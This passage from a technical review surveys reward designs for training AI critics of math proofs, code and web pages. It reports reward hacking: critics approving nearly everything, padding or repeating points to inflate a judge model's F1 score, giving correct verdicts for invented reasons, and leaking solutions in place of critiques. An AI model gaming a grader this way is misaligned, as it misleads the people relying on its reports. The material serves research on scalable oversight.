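The conservative critics are harder to explain, since a reward for final correctness sets the right threshold. One likely reason is that repairs seldom succeeded. If an objection repaired only 10% of wrong answers, the threshold would fall to 41%, and the 3-billion-parameter reviser was already right about 66% of the time. A critic that couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones would then earn the most reward by approving everything. The paper attributes the conservatism to all three rewards being based on the reviser's answers, not on whether the critic's verdict was correct.

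### Training the verdict first

*Critique-RL* therefore trains in two stages. In the first, the critic earns 1 if its verdict on the original answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and the reviser plays no part. The second stage maximizes

$$r_{\text{refine}} + \beta_1\, r_{\text{dis}} - \beta_2\, D_{\text{KL}}$$

where r_refine is the final correctness reward, r_dis is the verdict reward from the first stage, and the last term penalizes moving away from the critic that the first stage produced. The main text sets β₁ to 0.2 and an appendix sets it to 0.9, but the appendix also reports that the results aren't sensitive to the choice.

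The table shows results for a critic and a reviser, each with 7 billion parameters. The first figure in each cell is the percentage of answers that were right after revision, and the second is the percentage of verdicts that were correct. AQuA is a set of multiple-choice word problems.

| Critic | MATH | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7 / – | 75.7 / – | 63.4 / – |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 51.8 / 67.6 | 78.8 / 79.4 | 59.5 / 68.7 |
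| CTRL, as rerun for the comparison | 53.9 / 71.4 | 81.4 / 83.4 | 65.0 / 71.7 |
| *Critique-RL* | 58.4 / 85.2 | 87.7 / 90.4 | 65.8 / 78.1 |

The two-stage critic raised accuracy by an average of 9.0 points over having no critic, though by only 2.4 points on AQuA.

The ablations suggest that checking the verdict matters more than having a separate first stage. With the smaller model, the full method scored 48.6% on MATH. The score fell to 47.6% when training skipped the first stage and applied both rewards from the start, and to 47.3% when it kept the first stage but dropped the verdict reward and the penalty from the second. With the verdict reward in place, the choice of correction reward made little difference. The change reward gave 48.2%, and the weighted repair reward, which had performed poorly alone, gave 47.7%.

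The clearest sign of one-sided verdicts is in an appendix, where the critics reviewed answers from a stronger reasoning model. That model answered 21.6% of TheoremQA's university-level questions correctly, so a critic that approved every answer would be correct 21.6% of the time. The CTRL critic was correct 21.3% of the time. It caught at most 27% of the wrong answers, which would require it to have misjudged every right one, and it probably caught almost none.

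The two-stage critic scored 51.1% on the same questions. The paper presents this as double the baselines' results, but a critic that called every answer wrong would have scored 78%.

Revision raised the share of correct answers from 21.6% to 29.0% with CTRL's critic and to 30.4% with the two-stage critic. A critic that approves nearly everything can't be identifying the errors, so most of this gain probably came from giving the reviser a second attempt.

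*Critique-RL* also adapted the verdict reward to summaries, which aren't simply right or wrong. The critic rated each summary from 1 to 10 and received more reward the closer its rating was to a reward model's. Its average error fell from 2.8 points to 1.0. The reward model also preferred the summaries revised with the critic's critiques, but it had also supplied the training signal.

### When a verdict reward is one-sided too

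Rewarding correct verdicts doesn't always stop a critic from favoring one verdict. In the invented example, a critic that called every answer right would earn 70% of the maximum verdict reward, the same as one that caught 20 of the 30 errors but objected to 20 right answers.

A critic can approve almost everything even before reinforcement learning begins, as *Stepwise Think-Critique* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025) shows. Its 1.5-billion-parameter model solves a mathematics problem one step at a time and writes a short critique and a verdict after each step. The model first learned this format through supervised training on critiques by GPT-5. After that training, it accepted 98.8% of right final answers but rejected only 11.4% of wrong ones.

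The team then rewarded the model when its verdict on the final answer was correct. The table shows averages over five benchmarks.

| Training | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 98.8 | 11.4 |
| Reinforcement learning without the verdict reward | 95.7 | 21.2 |
| Reinforcement learning with the verdict reward | 89.8 | 42.6 |

The model still missed more than half of the wrong answers, but its verdicts were far more balanced. Overall accuracy would hardly show the change. It rose only from 75% to 76% by a rough calculation, given that about 27% of the answers were wrong after supervised training and 29% after reinforcement learning.

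GRPO may explain why such a simple reward still corrected the imbalance. The team sampled eight solutions to each problem. The model learns nothing from accepting eight right answers, but if it rejects only one of eight wrong answers, that rejection gets a large advantage. Rare detections therefore influence training much more than routine approvals do.

When one model writes both the answer and the critique, it could also earn reward by writing obviously wrong answers and then correctly rejecting them. The team guarded against this by applying the verdict reward only to the words of the critiques. The published scores show no sign of the problem, since the share of right answers rose from 41.2% in the original model to 48.4%. The experiment covers one small model and one training run.

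*Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page*, the October 2026 paper on building web pages, builds balance into the reward. In its system, WebLoop, the critic reads a page's code and judges whether it meets each requirement, without seeing any test results. Its diagnosis score is

$$D = a_{\text{fail}} + a_{\text{pass}} - 1$$

where a_fail is the share of failed requirements that it identifies and a_pass is the share of satisfied requirements that it accepts. For a page that meets eight of its ten requirements, a critic that accepts everything is right 80% of the time but has a D of 0. So does a critic that rejects everything. A critic that catches one of the two failures and accepts seven of the other eight is also right 80% of the time, but its D is 0.375.

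For the first 15 updates, the critic's reward is D alone. After that it is H + 0.2D, where H is the average improvement over three separate revisions made with the critique. CTRL made only one revision per critique, so its reward depended more on chance.

The next table compares rewards for the critic in a model with 9 billion parameters. Each cell gives the first draft's score and then the revised page's score on a benchmark of working web pages.

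| Critic's reward | WebRise | WebGen-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| No critique, just a second pass | 35.6 → 40.0 | 22.6 → 26.7 |
| Diagnosis only | 36.9 → 40.5 | 26.6 → 33.2 |
| Improvement only | 34.3 → 38.0 | 22.7 → 34.6 |
| Both from the start | 37.3 → 39.5 | 29.1 → 33.2 |
| Diagnosis first, then both | 39.1 → 41.5 | 34.2 → 38.9 |

The staged reward produced the best pages on both benchmarks, which the paper presents as evidence for teaching diagnosis first. But one model plays all three roles, and most of the staged version's lead was already there in its first drafts. On WebGen-Bench, revision added 4.7 points with the staged reward and 11.9 points when the critic was rewarded only for improvement. Better drafts leave less to fix, so these gains aren't fully comparable. Still, the results are stronger evidence that staging improves page building than that it improves critiques.

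On WebRise, a second pass without a critique scored higher than two of the four versions with a critic. Compared with the first draft alone, those two critics would have seemed responsible for an improvement that the reviser could have made without them. The critiques made a clearer difference on WebGen-Bench, where all four versions beat the second pass by at least 6.5 points.

The same paper adapted the *Critique-RL* method to web pages. The adapted method scored 33.8 on WebRise and 28.5 on WebGen-Bench, compared with 32.8 and 31.1 for an untrained model that generated, critiqued and revised. The two-stage remedy therefore didn't clearly carry over from mathematics to web pages, at least in a competing team's implementation.

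### Paying for changes in correctness

A one-sided critic does less damage if the reviser doesn't simply obey it. In ReCrit, Xu and colleagues trained the reviser to judge when to change its answer, using weights of 1 for repairing a wrong answer, 0.6 for keeping a right one, -1 for abandoning a right one and -0.1 for staying wrong.

In the invented example, these weights would give 39.0 to a reviser that changed nothing, 36.2 to one that repaired 12 answers and broke 10, and 46.2 to one that repaired 8 and broke 1. They rightly favour the selective reviser, but they also rank changing nothing above repairing 12 answers and breaking 10, which would leave two more right answers. Under the earlier assumptions about success rates, changing an answer increases the expected reward only if the answer's chance of being right is below 66%, whereas the threshold that maximizes accuracy is 74%.

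The mix of challenging, neutral and supportive messages also helps keep the model from learning to change its answer whenever someone criticizes it, which could happen if it were trained only on challenges, or from learning never to change its answer, which could happen if it were trained only on supportive messages.

The next table shows how each addition affected the 9-billion-parameter model, as percentages of all questions, averaged over three science benchmarks.

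| Training | Repaired | Broken |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Reward for the final answer | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| Reward for changes in correctness | 7.5 | 3.3 |
| With adjusted weights | 7.3 | 2.2 |
| With more weight on the answer after criticism | 8.1 | 1.7 |
| With a separate module that picks the final answer | 13.5 | 4.6 |

Rewarding the final answer had almost no net effect. Rewarding changes in correctness nearly doubled the repairs without increasing the breakages. The separate module added more repairs but also more than doubled the breakages, so the full system's results don't show the effect of the reward alone.

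The small penalty for staying wrong also mattered. In a separate test, raising it from 0 to 0.1 increased repairs from 3.5% to 5.1%. At 0.4, repairs fell sharply and the model abandoned more right answers, presumably because it had learned to change answers it could not fix.

### Flooding and repetition

A critic can pick the right answer and still explain its choice poorly. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* studies models that read two answers, write critiques of both and pick the better one. A guess is right half the time, so rewarding the right choice also reinforces many bad critiques. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly on a set of human comparisons, its critique was flawed 26% of the time. The figure was 44% for a specialised model with 7 billion parameters. The team counted a critique as flawed if it didn't match a person's closely enough, so some of these critiques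 may have made valid points that the person had left out.

To reward the critique itself, the team first tried recall, measured against the points in a human critique. Recall doesn't penalize extra points, so the model learned to produce too many. Its reward rose while its benchmark results got worse.

Recall had looked like the best choice beforehand. The team had labelled 49 critiques as sound or flawed and tested how well different measures reproduced the labels. Recall over all the human's points, computed by Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched 46 of the labels, more than any other measure. But the models that wrote those critiques hadn't been trained to maximize recall. Training on a measure changes the critiques that models write, so a measure that is accurate on existing critiques can still be a poor reward.

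The team switched to F1 and had GPT-5 mini compare only the core points of the two critiques, leaving out nitpicks. A critique earns the additional reward if its F1 is above 0.5 and the model also chose the better answer. If the human critique has n core points and the model's critique has m, including all n of the human's, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2n}{m+n}$$

If a critique makes m points and matches all n human points, its F1 is above 0.5 when m is less than 3n. With two human points, a critique can match both, add up to three unmatched points, and still earn full reward. A critique with 20 points would score too low for full reward, but one with moderate padding would not. Adding nitpicks may not lower the reward at all, because the comparison ignores them.

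After longer training, the model got around the new measure by repeating the same points. Its responses became extremely long, and its critique reward kept rising while it chose the better answer less often.

The paper doesn't explain how repetition raised the score, but double counting would raise it. Suppose the human critique makes two core points and the model's critique contains one of them and one false point. Precision and recall are both 0.5, so F1 is also 0.5, just too low to earn the reward. If the model states the true point five times and GPT-5 mini counts each statement as a match, precision rises to 5/6 and F1 to 0.63.

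As a remedy, the team instructed GPT-5 mini to check for repeated arguments before comparing the critiques. The paper describes both exploits but gives no numbers, so it's unclear how common they were or how completely the instruction worked.

Where no human critique was available, a second model predicted the critique reward. Its predictions became less accurate as the critic's writing changed, so the team kept it accurate by retraining it at every step on new critiques that they could compare with human ones. The recall reward had the same problem, as it graded critiques well only until training changed them.

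With these fixes, the 7-billion-parameter model chose the better answer 63.4% of the time on average across the seven reported benchmarks, compared with 61.6% for the same model without the critique reward. The paper gives the 63.4% average as 64.8%, which doesn't match the individual scores.

The critiques changed more. They contained 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, while critiques from a model rewarded only for its choices contained 1,633 and relied on general praise such as "clear" and "comprehensive". They were also more useful for revision. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote programs by making only the changes the critiques suggested, 87.2% passed a coding benchmark, compared with 82.3% when it used the other model's critiques.

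### Writing the solution instead of a critique

CTRL's prompt forbids the critic from writing the solution because the reviser could copy it. For example, a critic reviewing the averaging function could earn full reward by supplying a complete, correct function without mentioning the divisor.

This doesn't affect a test suite, which only runs the final program. But a person who wants to know whether the original function is sound now has two programs to check and no explanation of how they differ. If they can't write the function themselves, they may not be able to tell which one is right, and the replacement could contain a new error. A critique that points to the divisor lets them confirm one specific claim, which is why people wanted critics.

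A critic earns more reward by supplying an answer than by criticizing when it is more likely to solve the problem than the reviser is to succeed after an honest critique. In CTRL and *Critique-RL*, the critic and reviser start from the same base model, so the critic gains little from supplying answers at first. But only the critic keeps training, and if reinforcement learning also makes it better at solving the problems, its answers will help the reviser more and more.

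CTRL's reward includes no check on whether the critic follows the prompt. *Critique-RL* doesn't report how often its critiques contain the answer, so the share of the correction reward that comes from leaked answers is unknown.

Some indirect evidence suggests that leaks aren't the whole explanation. Training the 7-billion-parameter model directly to solve MATH problems raised its accuracy only to 49.8%, while the reviser reached 58.4% with the two-stage critic's help. If the critic solved problems about as well as the directly trained model and dictated every answer, the reviser would score well below 58.4%. But the critic could do better by dictating answers only when it judged the first attempt to be wrong, so the comparison doesn't rule out leaks.

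A more direct test would remove all code and final answers from the critiques and run the reviser again. A large drop in accuracy would suggest that the reviser had been copying. The result would need careful interpretation, because some good critiques contain most of the solution. For example, explaining that the averaging function should divide by the number of positive numbers nearly gives away the correct line.

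The test would also need a control for corrections that the model can make without any information from the critique. ReCrit's messages contained nothing about the question, yet the fully trained 9-billion-parameter system corrected 13.5% of its answers after reading them. A reward for corrections would have credited each of these to a critique that said nothing about the question.

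## Rewarding accurate critiques directly in mathematical proof, from November 2025

A correction reward needs a revised answer that a program can check, and a mathematical proof usually doesn't provide one. Test suites can't check proofs, and many proofs have no final answer. Even when there is one, a correct answer doesn't show that the reasoning is valid. For example, crossing out the sixes in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, by an invalid method.

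In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), which describes a method that rewards the critique itself. The researchers first trained a critic to grade proofs as experts do, then added a second model to check the critic's reasons.

### The right grade for an invented reason

The team collected 17,503 competition problems that require proofs and had a language model write proofs for them. Mathematicians graded a random sample, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound one with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 to one with a fatal error or critical gap. The paper doesn't give the size of the sample.

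The critic (the paper calls it a verifier) reads a problem and a proof, without a reference solution. It describes any flaws and predicts the grade. If s is the expert's grade and s′ the critic's prediction, the reward is

$$R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}}, \qquad R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

where R_format is 1 if the response has the required layout and 0 otherwise.

Like the verdict reward in *Critique-RL*'s first stage, this reward does not depend on the critique's reasons. For example, a proof that n² + n is even for every integer n might read: "n² + n equals n(n + 1). If n is even, the product is even." The proof leaves out odd n. If an expert treats this as an omitted detail and gives the proof 0.5, a critique that points out the missing case and predicts 0.5 earns the full reward. A critique that predicts 0.5 but wrongly claims the factorization is incorrect also earns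 the full reward.

### The meta-verifier

To close the loophole, Shao and colleagues trained a meta-verifier, a model that reads the problem, the proof and the critique, and judges whether the reported flaws exist and justify the grade. Experts first scored a set of the critic's analyses as 0, 0.5 or 1. The meta-verifier then learned by reinforcement learning to write its own assessment of an analysis and predict the expert's score. The critic's new reward was

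$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

where R_meta is the meta-verifier's score. The table applies the published rubric to five critiques of the proof above, assuming that the meta-verifier makes no mistakes.

| Critique | Predicted grade | R_score | R_meta | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd n is missing | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The factorization is wrong | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
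| Both of these claims | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Odd n is missing, but the grade is too harsh | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| No flaws | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Without the meta-verifier, the first three critiques would all have earned 1.

The last row gets an R_meta of 1 because the meta-verifier is instructed to accept any critique that reports no flaws, even if the proof has obvious errors. R_meta therefore measures precision, and only R_score penalizes a missed flaw. In this example, approving the proof earns as much as finding the real gap and inventing a second one. A critique that finds one of two flaws can also earn full reward if it predicts the right grade.

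On proofs kept out of training, the average quality score of the critic's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 while its grading accuracy stayed the same, so accuracy alone would not have shown the problem or the improvement. But the quality scores came from the meta-verifier, which also supplied the reward, so some of the increase may come from analyses that the meta-verifier wrongly scores highly. The paper gives no expert scores for the analyses from before and after the change.

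The team also used the critic to train a model that writes proofs and then critiques them. When asked to do both at once, the untrained model tended to call its proofs correct even when the critic easily found flaws. The team therefore based 0.76 of the reward on the proof's grade and 0.24 on the accuracy of the self-critique. A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the model correctly explains why it fails, and nothing if the model calls it perfect.

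### Replacing the experts' grades

As the proofs improved, their errors became subtler and took experts longer to find. The team first gave the experts several critiques of each proof to help them, then automated the labelling:

1. The critic writes n separate analyses of a proof.
2. The meta-verifier assesses each analysis that reports a flaw m times. The analysis counts as valid if most of the assessments confirm it.
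3. If at least k valid analyses give the lowest grade that any analysis gave, that grade becomes the label.
4. If no analysis contains a confirmed flaw, the label is 1. The team discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

If one analysis has a 10% chance of finding a subtle flaw, 32 independent analyses will all miss it only about 3% of the time. But if the critic can never find a certain kind of flaw, the procedure labels a proof with such a flaw as perfect. That is worse than leaving the proof out, because a later critic would lose reward for finding the flaw.

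This procedure replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgements but give no figures. People still graded the original proofs, scored the analyses that trained the meta-verifier, labelled proofs in the earlier rounds and wrote the rubrics. SCRIT's self-validation also used a model to check critiques, but that step only filtered training data and didn't learn from expert scores.

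The best external evidence comes from three competitions, including the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, with 24 problems in total. Experts judged the final model's solutions to 20 problems completely correct, and each had passed 64 separate checks by the model itself. For the other problems, the model typically identified real flaws in its own proofs. This suggests that its critiques were sound at this level, though the sample is small.

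### AdvancedMathBench: a meta-verifier with an answer key

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, made the meta-verifier's task easier by giving it an expert's notes. The project covers proofs at the undergraduate and doctoral qualifying-exam levels. Experts read each model-written proof, marked the first fatal error and any smaller errors before it, and explained what was wrong. The meta-verifier, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, compares the critique with these notes and assigns one of four rewards:

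- 1 if the critique finds all the relevant errors and makes no significant false claims, or correctly approves a sound proof.
- 0.75 if it finds the fatal error but misses smaller ones or adds a few minor false claims.
- 0.5 if the verdict is right but the reasons are weak or wrong.
- 0 if the verdict is wrong.

People agreed with the meta-verifier's assessments 96.7% of the time. The reward is more lenient than DeepSeek's, because a critique that correctly rejects a proof for an invented reason still gets half credit. If a critique reports a real flaw that the expert overlooked, the rubric counts it as a false claim, unless the flaw comes after the fatal error.

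The same scoring gives an idea of how often models correctly reject a proof but give wrong or incomplete reasons. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs in the benchmark, but its score fell to 55.1 when its reasons also counted. The average fall across 11 models was 12.3 points. These drops don't show how many flaws the models invented, because they include incomplete reasons as well as wrong ones. Even so, they suggest that a reward for verdicts alone would reinforce many poor critiques. *ProofVerifier* (2026) still used a binary reward, together with a model that judged fluency, but that model could approve a fluent critique that describes an invented flaw.

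Kong and colleagues trained their own critic from a model with 35 billion parameters and tested it on 94 held-out proofs. The table gives the percentage of valid proofs accepted, the percentage of invalid proofs rejected, and the harmonic mean of the two. Rows two through six each add one component to the row above.

| Critic | Valid accepted | Invalid rejected | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
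| Before training | 76.1 | 51.6 | 61.5 |
| Reward for the verdict only | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.4 |
| Reward for reasons as well | 66.1 | 72.1 | 69.0 |
| More expert-labelled proofs | 56.8 | 79.8 | 66.4 |
| More valid proofs | 81.4 | 77.0 | 79.1 |
| Eight passes that must all accept | 79.4 | 85.0 | 82.1 |
| GPT-5.5, highest setting | 63.2 | 80.0 | 70.6 |

Training raised the score by 17.6 points, and the eight passes added another 3.0. Rewarding the reasons raised the score by 2.6 points more than rewarding only the verdict, a difference of a few verdicts on 94 proofs. Adding more data raised it by 10.1 points in all. The useful additions were about 1,200 valid proofs, made by correcting flawed proofs with the experts' suggestions and keeping the corrected versions that strong models approved. Without them, the critic had learned from mostly invalid proofs and rejected too many valid ones.

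The trained critic already led GPT-5.5 by 8.5 points with a single pass, entirely because it accepted more valid proofs. It rejected slightly fewer invalid ones. On the full benchmark, GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, and the team attributed 94 of these rejections to excessive strictness, such as treating a conventional omission as a real error. The trained critic therefore probably learned more about how much rigour these experts expected than about how to find errors that GPT-5.5 missed.

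Two other details may favour the trained critic. It receives a reference solution, and the paper doesn't make clear whether GPT-5.5 had one in this comparison. The 94 proofs were new to the critic, but it may have trained on other proofs of the same problems. The scores cover only verdicts, so they don't show whether rewarding the critic's reasons improved them.

### What eight passes can't catch

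The eight-pass rule is based on the assumption that a critic may notice a subtle flaw on one pass and miss it on another. If each pass independently accepted valid proofs at the critic's average rate of 81.4%, only 19% of them would be accepted on all eight passes, but 79.4% were. With independent passes, almost no invalid proofs would be accepted all eight times, but 15% were.

The critic's verdict on a given proof therefore hardly varied from one pass to the next, which explains why the rule rejected so few good proofs and why it added only 3.0 points. If DeepSeek's critic behaves similarly, it will miss many of the same flaws across a large number of analyses, and the automatic labelling will count the proofs containing them as perfect.

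*Stellar Colosseum* (2026), a system for mathematical research, also rejects a proof for one concrete fatal defect, however many reviews approve it. Under such a rule, one invented flaw can get a correct proof rejected. DeepSeek's procedure guards against this by having the meta-verifier confirm each reported flaw, but the eight-pass rule has no such check.

### Regions that a rule can check

A critic could also give its reasons in a form that a program can score. Zhang, Liu and colleagues tried this for generated images in *OmniVerifier-M1* (May 2026). The critic judges whether an image matches its prompt and, if not, draws a box around the faulty region. The reward is the Jaccard index between the areas of the critic's box and a reference box. Critic-V used the same index to compare lists of errors.

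Suppose both boxes are 10 units square and the critic's is 5 units too far to the right. They share 50 of the 150 square units they cover together, so the reward is 0.33.

The team compared boxes with written explanations, which a small language model checked against reference explanations. The critic started from Qwen3-VL-8B, and its accuracy on a benchmark of image judgements rose from 65.4% to 67.1% with boxes and to 67.0% with explanations. Scoring a box took about a thousandth of the time needed to score an explanation, but this shortened each training step by only about 21%.

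Boxes and explanations tie on accuracy, though Zhang and colleagues describe this as boxes beating explanations. Their claim that the rule prevents reward hacking is true only in that there is no judge model to fool. A box shows where a fault is but doesn't identify it. If a prompt asks for a red cup and the image shows a blue one, a critic that boxes the cup for the wrong reason, such as a missing handle, still gets the full reward. The closest equivalent in a proof is the number of the faulty step, which would have the same limitation. The method also needs people or models to draw the reference boxes.

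Their second finding is relevant to DeepSeek's formula. When the rewards for the verdict and the reason are multiplied, a critic that gets the verdict wrong learns nothing about finding the fault. The team therefore trained the two skills on separate copies of the data, which raised accuracy from 67.1% to 68.0%. For text critiques, separating the rewards would have a drawback, because a critique with the right verdict and an invented reason would again earn the full verdict reward.

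### Who checks the meta-verifier?

A meta-verifier is another model that can be wrong. DeepSeek's version has the same loophole it was built to close. Its training rewarded it for matching the experts' quality scores, regardless of its reasons, so it could give a bad critique the right low score for an invented reason. A third model could check the second, but it would also need to be checked.

Shao and colleagues reply that checking a named flaw is easier than finding one, and that models need fewer examples to learn to check. The first point is plausible for many claims, such as the complaint about the factorization, which anyone can test by multiplying out n(n + 1). It is less plausible for a claim that one step doesn't follow from the last, because refuting it may require writing the missing argument. They give no measurements for either part of their reply. The 96.7% agreement in AdvancedMathBench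 doesn't settle whether they are right, because an expert had already found the flaws there.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested a similar idea with 32 college graduates and multiple-choice questions. On school mathematics, those who answered a question directly were right 66.3% of the time, those who first read two other people's solutions were right 82.5% of the time, and those who also read two critiques of those solutions were right 90.6% of the time.

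Part of that increase comes from seeing more opinions. A majority vote among critiques, with about the same total effort, scored 86.6%. On the other four tasks, reading critiques beat voting by at most 2.6 points, and on one it had no advantage. The participants also had to choose an answer rather than decide whether a reported flaw existed.

People did benefit from critiques by a stronger model. On harder mathematics questions, they scored 43.8% alone and 70.3% when they judged critiques by Qwen2.5-72B, whose own answers were right 63.3% of the time. Adding another layer of critiques lowered their accuracy in three of four tests, so extra layers don't keep making the task easier.

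Models did worse as judges. When one of two critiques had the right answer, Qwen2.5-14B reached that answer 55.7% of the time, and when both were wrong, it reached the right answer only 1.6% of the time. Qwen2.5-14B was a small, previous-generation model with no training for the task, so this is weak evidence about how a trained meta-verifier would perform, but it does show that models don't necessarily judge critiques well.

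Another response is to end the chain with something other than a model. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) used Lean, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. Claude models wrote each step of a proof in both ordinary prose and Lean, without seeing whether the Lean code worked, so all the errors were natural. Steps before the first one that failed in Lean counted as correct, and the failing step and all later steps counted as incorrect. The final set had 10,634 proofs and no human labels.

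But Lean can also reject a sound step because of a mistake in the formal code, so a second model had to decide whether each failure was mathematical. The team checked those decisions by having Claude Opus 5 review some of the rejected steps. It considered 26 of 60 steps sound in the two most common classes of mathematical error, though it is also a model and could be wrong. The team accepts that most of these 26 were probably correct steps with faulty code, so many of the "incorrect" labels are wrong.

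A critic with 4 billion parameters still scored higher on four of five benchmarks when trained on these labels than after the same amount of training on PRM800K's human labels. On Hard2Verify, which tests difficult proofs, it scored 72.8 compared with 63.1. The exception was ProcessBench, where the solutions are shorter and more like PRM800K's, and it scored 74.9 compared with 83.0. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues didn't train a critic on the same proofs with labels from a language model, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from Lean rather than from practising on proofs.

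## Do inserted errors resemble natural ones? Tests from December 2025 to July 2026

An inserted error and a natural one can have exactly the same effect. The edited averaging function adds up the positive numbers but divides by the length of the whole list. Now suppose a model misreads the request and thinks that negative numbers should count as zeros. It writes:

```
def average_positive(numbers):
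    total = sum(max(n, 0) for n in numbers)
    return total / len(numbers)
```

The two functions behave identically on every list, so a reader can tell them apart only by looking at the code. In the edited version, the list of positive numbers is right next to the wrong divisor, which makes the bug easy to see, and changing one word fixes it. The misread version is consistent throughout, so the reader has to compare it with the request to see that it is wrong, and fixing it means rewriting most of the function.

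Whether inserted errors resemble natural ones is therefore three questions, which can have different answers: whether the errors look alike, whether they are equally hard to find or repair, and whether training on inserted errors helps with natural ones.

### Artificial faults in software testing

Mutation testing is based on the assumption that tests which catch small inserted faults will also catch real ones. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, checked this assumption on 357 faults that developers had found and fixed in five Java programs. For each fault, they compared the developers' tests with and without a test that exposes it. If that test also caught an inserted fault that the others had missed, they counted the real fault as coupled to an inserted one.

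By this measure, 73% of the real faults were coupled to an inserted fault. This is partly because many of the additional tests ran code that no earlier test had reached, so they were bound to catch more inserted faults. Of the 258 additional tests that reached no new code, 59% caught further inserted faults.

The other 95 real faults had no inserted counterpart. Just and colleagues judged that 25 needed stronger versions of the usual edits and 7 needed new kinds of edit. They could think of no suitable edit for the remaining 63. In one of the 25, a programmer had used `indexOf`, which finds the first full stop in a name, instead of `lastIndexOf`, which finds the last. The mutation tool had no edit to swap one for the other.

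*How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults* applied a stricter standard to 32,002 inserted faults and 144 real ones, taking into account how many tests failed and why. About half of the real faults had a strongly coupled inserted fault, but only 9.9% of the inserted faults were strongly coupled to a real one. The lower figure matters more for training because a critic trained on all the inserted faults would practice mostly on ones that aren't strongly coupled to a real fault, whereas a test suite needs only one strongly coupled inserted fault for each real one.

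The usual edits also produce an unrepresentative mix of errors. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) treats inserted faults as valid substitutes for natural ones in many settings, but warns that they may include too many simple arithmetic and logic bugs and too few flaws in algorithms and data structures.

None of this research had a person or model look for bugs by reading the code. Any test that exposes the bug in one of the two averaging functions also exposes it in the other, but a critic could easily spot the bug in the edited version and miss it in the version that came from a misreading. Coupling is therefore good evidence for using inserted faults to evaluate tests, but only weak evidence for using them to train critics.

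### CriticGPT's two collections of bugs

Faults that people insert by hand may differ from those a program inserts. Andrews (2005) concluded that program-made faults were similar to real ones but hand-made faults seemed harder to detect. McAleese and colleagues likewise found that the inserted bugs in CriticGPT's data were harder for people to catch than the reported ones, and the inserted bugs were also more severe.

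The difference in difficulty is weak evidence about natural errors in general, because somebody had already caught every reported bug. Suppose a reviewer has a 60% chance of catching each bug in the easier half of natural bugs and a 10% chance of catching each bug in the harder half, for an average of 35%. About 86% of the bugs that reviewers report will come from the easier half, so a second reviewer would catch 53% of the reported bugs. An inserted bug that reviewers catch 45% of the time would then look harder than the reported bugs, even though it is easier than the average natural bug.

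The difference in severity is more convincing. A reported bug entered the collection only if the rater gave the answer a low score, which should favour severe bugs, yet the inserted bugs were still more severe.

CriticGPT outperformed a similarly trained ChatGPT on reported bugs, which shows that its training carried over. But training on natural errors may explain part of that lead, because by the rough count above, over 40% of the answers in the training data were unmodified.

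The transfer from inserted bugs to reported ones was incomplete. Compared with the fully trained ChatGPT, the critic without search did better on inserted bugs than on reported ones. This is consistent with the critic's tendency to omit rarer types of error, though McAleese and colleagues don't list these types or count the omissions.

Their comparison also uses a different measure for each kind of bug. They measured how often a critique named one particular inserted bug, but for reported bugs they measured how often it included every clear and severe problem. A cautious critic that makes few comments would lose more on the second measure, even if it were equally good at finding both kinds of bug.

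### Copies of a model's own mistakes

An inserter could in principle avoid these differences by copying the errors a model really makes. In December 2025, *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* reported a test of this idea, which aimed to teach three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to notice and correct mistakes in their own working.

The team chose two tasks: multiplying four-digit numbers step by step, and solving 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles in which every move had to fill a cell that had only one possible digit left.

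The team trained models on correct solutions, studied the mistakes the models still made, and wrote a program to insert errors that imitated them. For multiplication, half of the errors the program inserted into addition steps were wrong carries, and the rest were changed digits or slightly wrong totals.

Each model then trained on a mixture in which 80% of the solutions were entirely correct and 20% had one to four inserted errors at random steps. An inserted error turned one step into three:

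1. The wrong step, such as 9,872 + 86,380 = 106,252.
2. The words "Ah! I made a mistake."
3. The correct step, 9,872 + 86,380 = 96,252.

The model learned to write the second and third of these but not the wrong step. For comparison, the team trained another copy of each model on correct solutions only.

The inserted errors improved accuracy only slightly. The gains in multiplication were under 5 percentage points. In Sudoku, two of the models improved by about 10 points and the third didn't improve.

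To find out why, the team cut off incorrect solutions after the first wrong step and had the trained model continue them. Some of the errors were inserted, and others were made naturally by the copy trained only on correct solutions. The table gives the percentage of errors that the models noticed or corrected, where the team published figures.

| Model and task | Inserted errors | Natural errors |
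|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, multiplication, noticed | 100 | 78 |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication, corrected | 99 | 40 |
| Gemma 3, multiplication, noticed | 83 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku, noticed | 94 | 8 |

In the Sudoku test, the team counted a move as wrong if the cell had more than one possible digit left, even if the model had picked the right one. Some of the natural "errors" may therefore have been correct digits placed too early. But some inserted errors were also correct digits placed too early, and the model detected nearly all of those.

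### Same errors, different places

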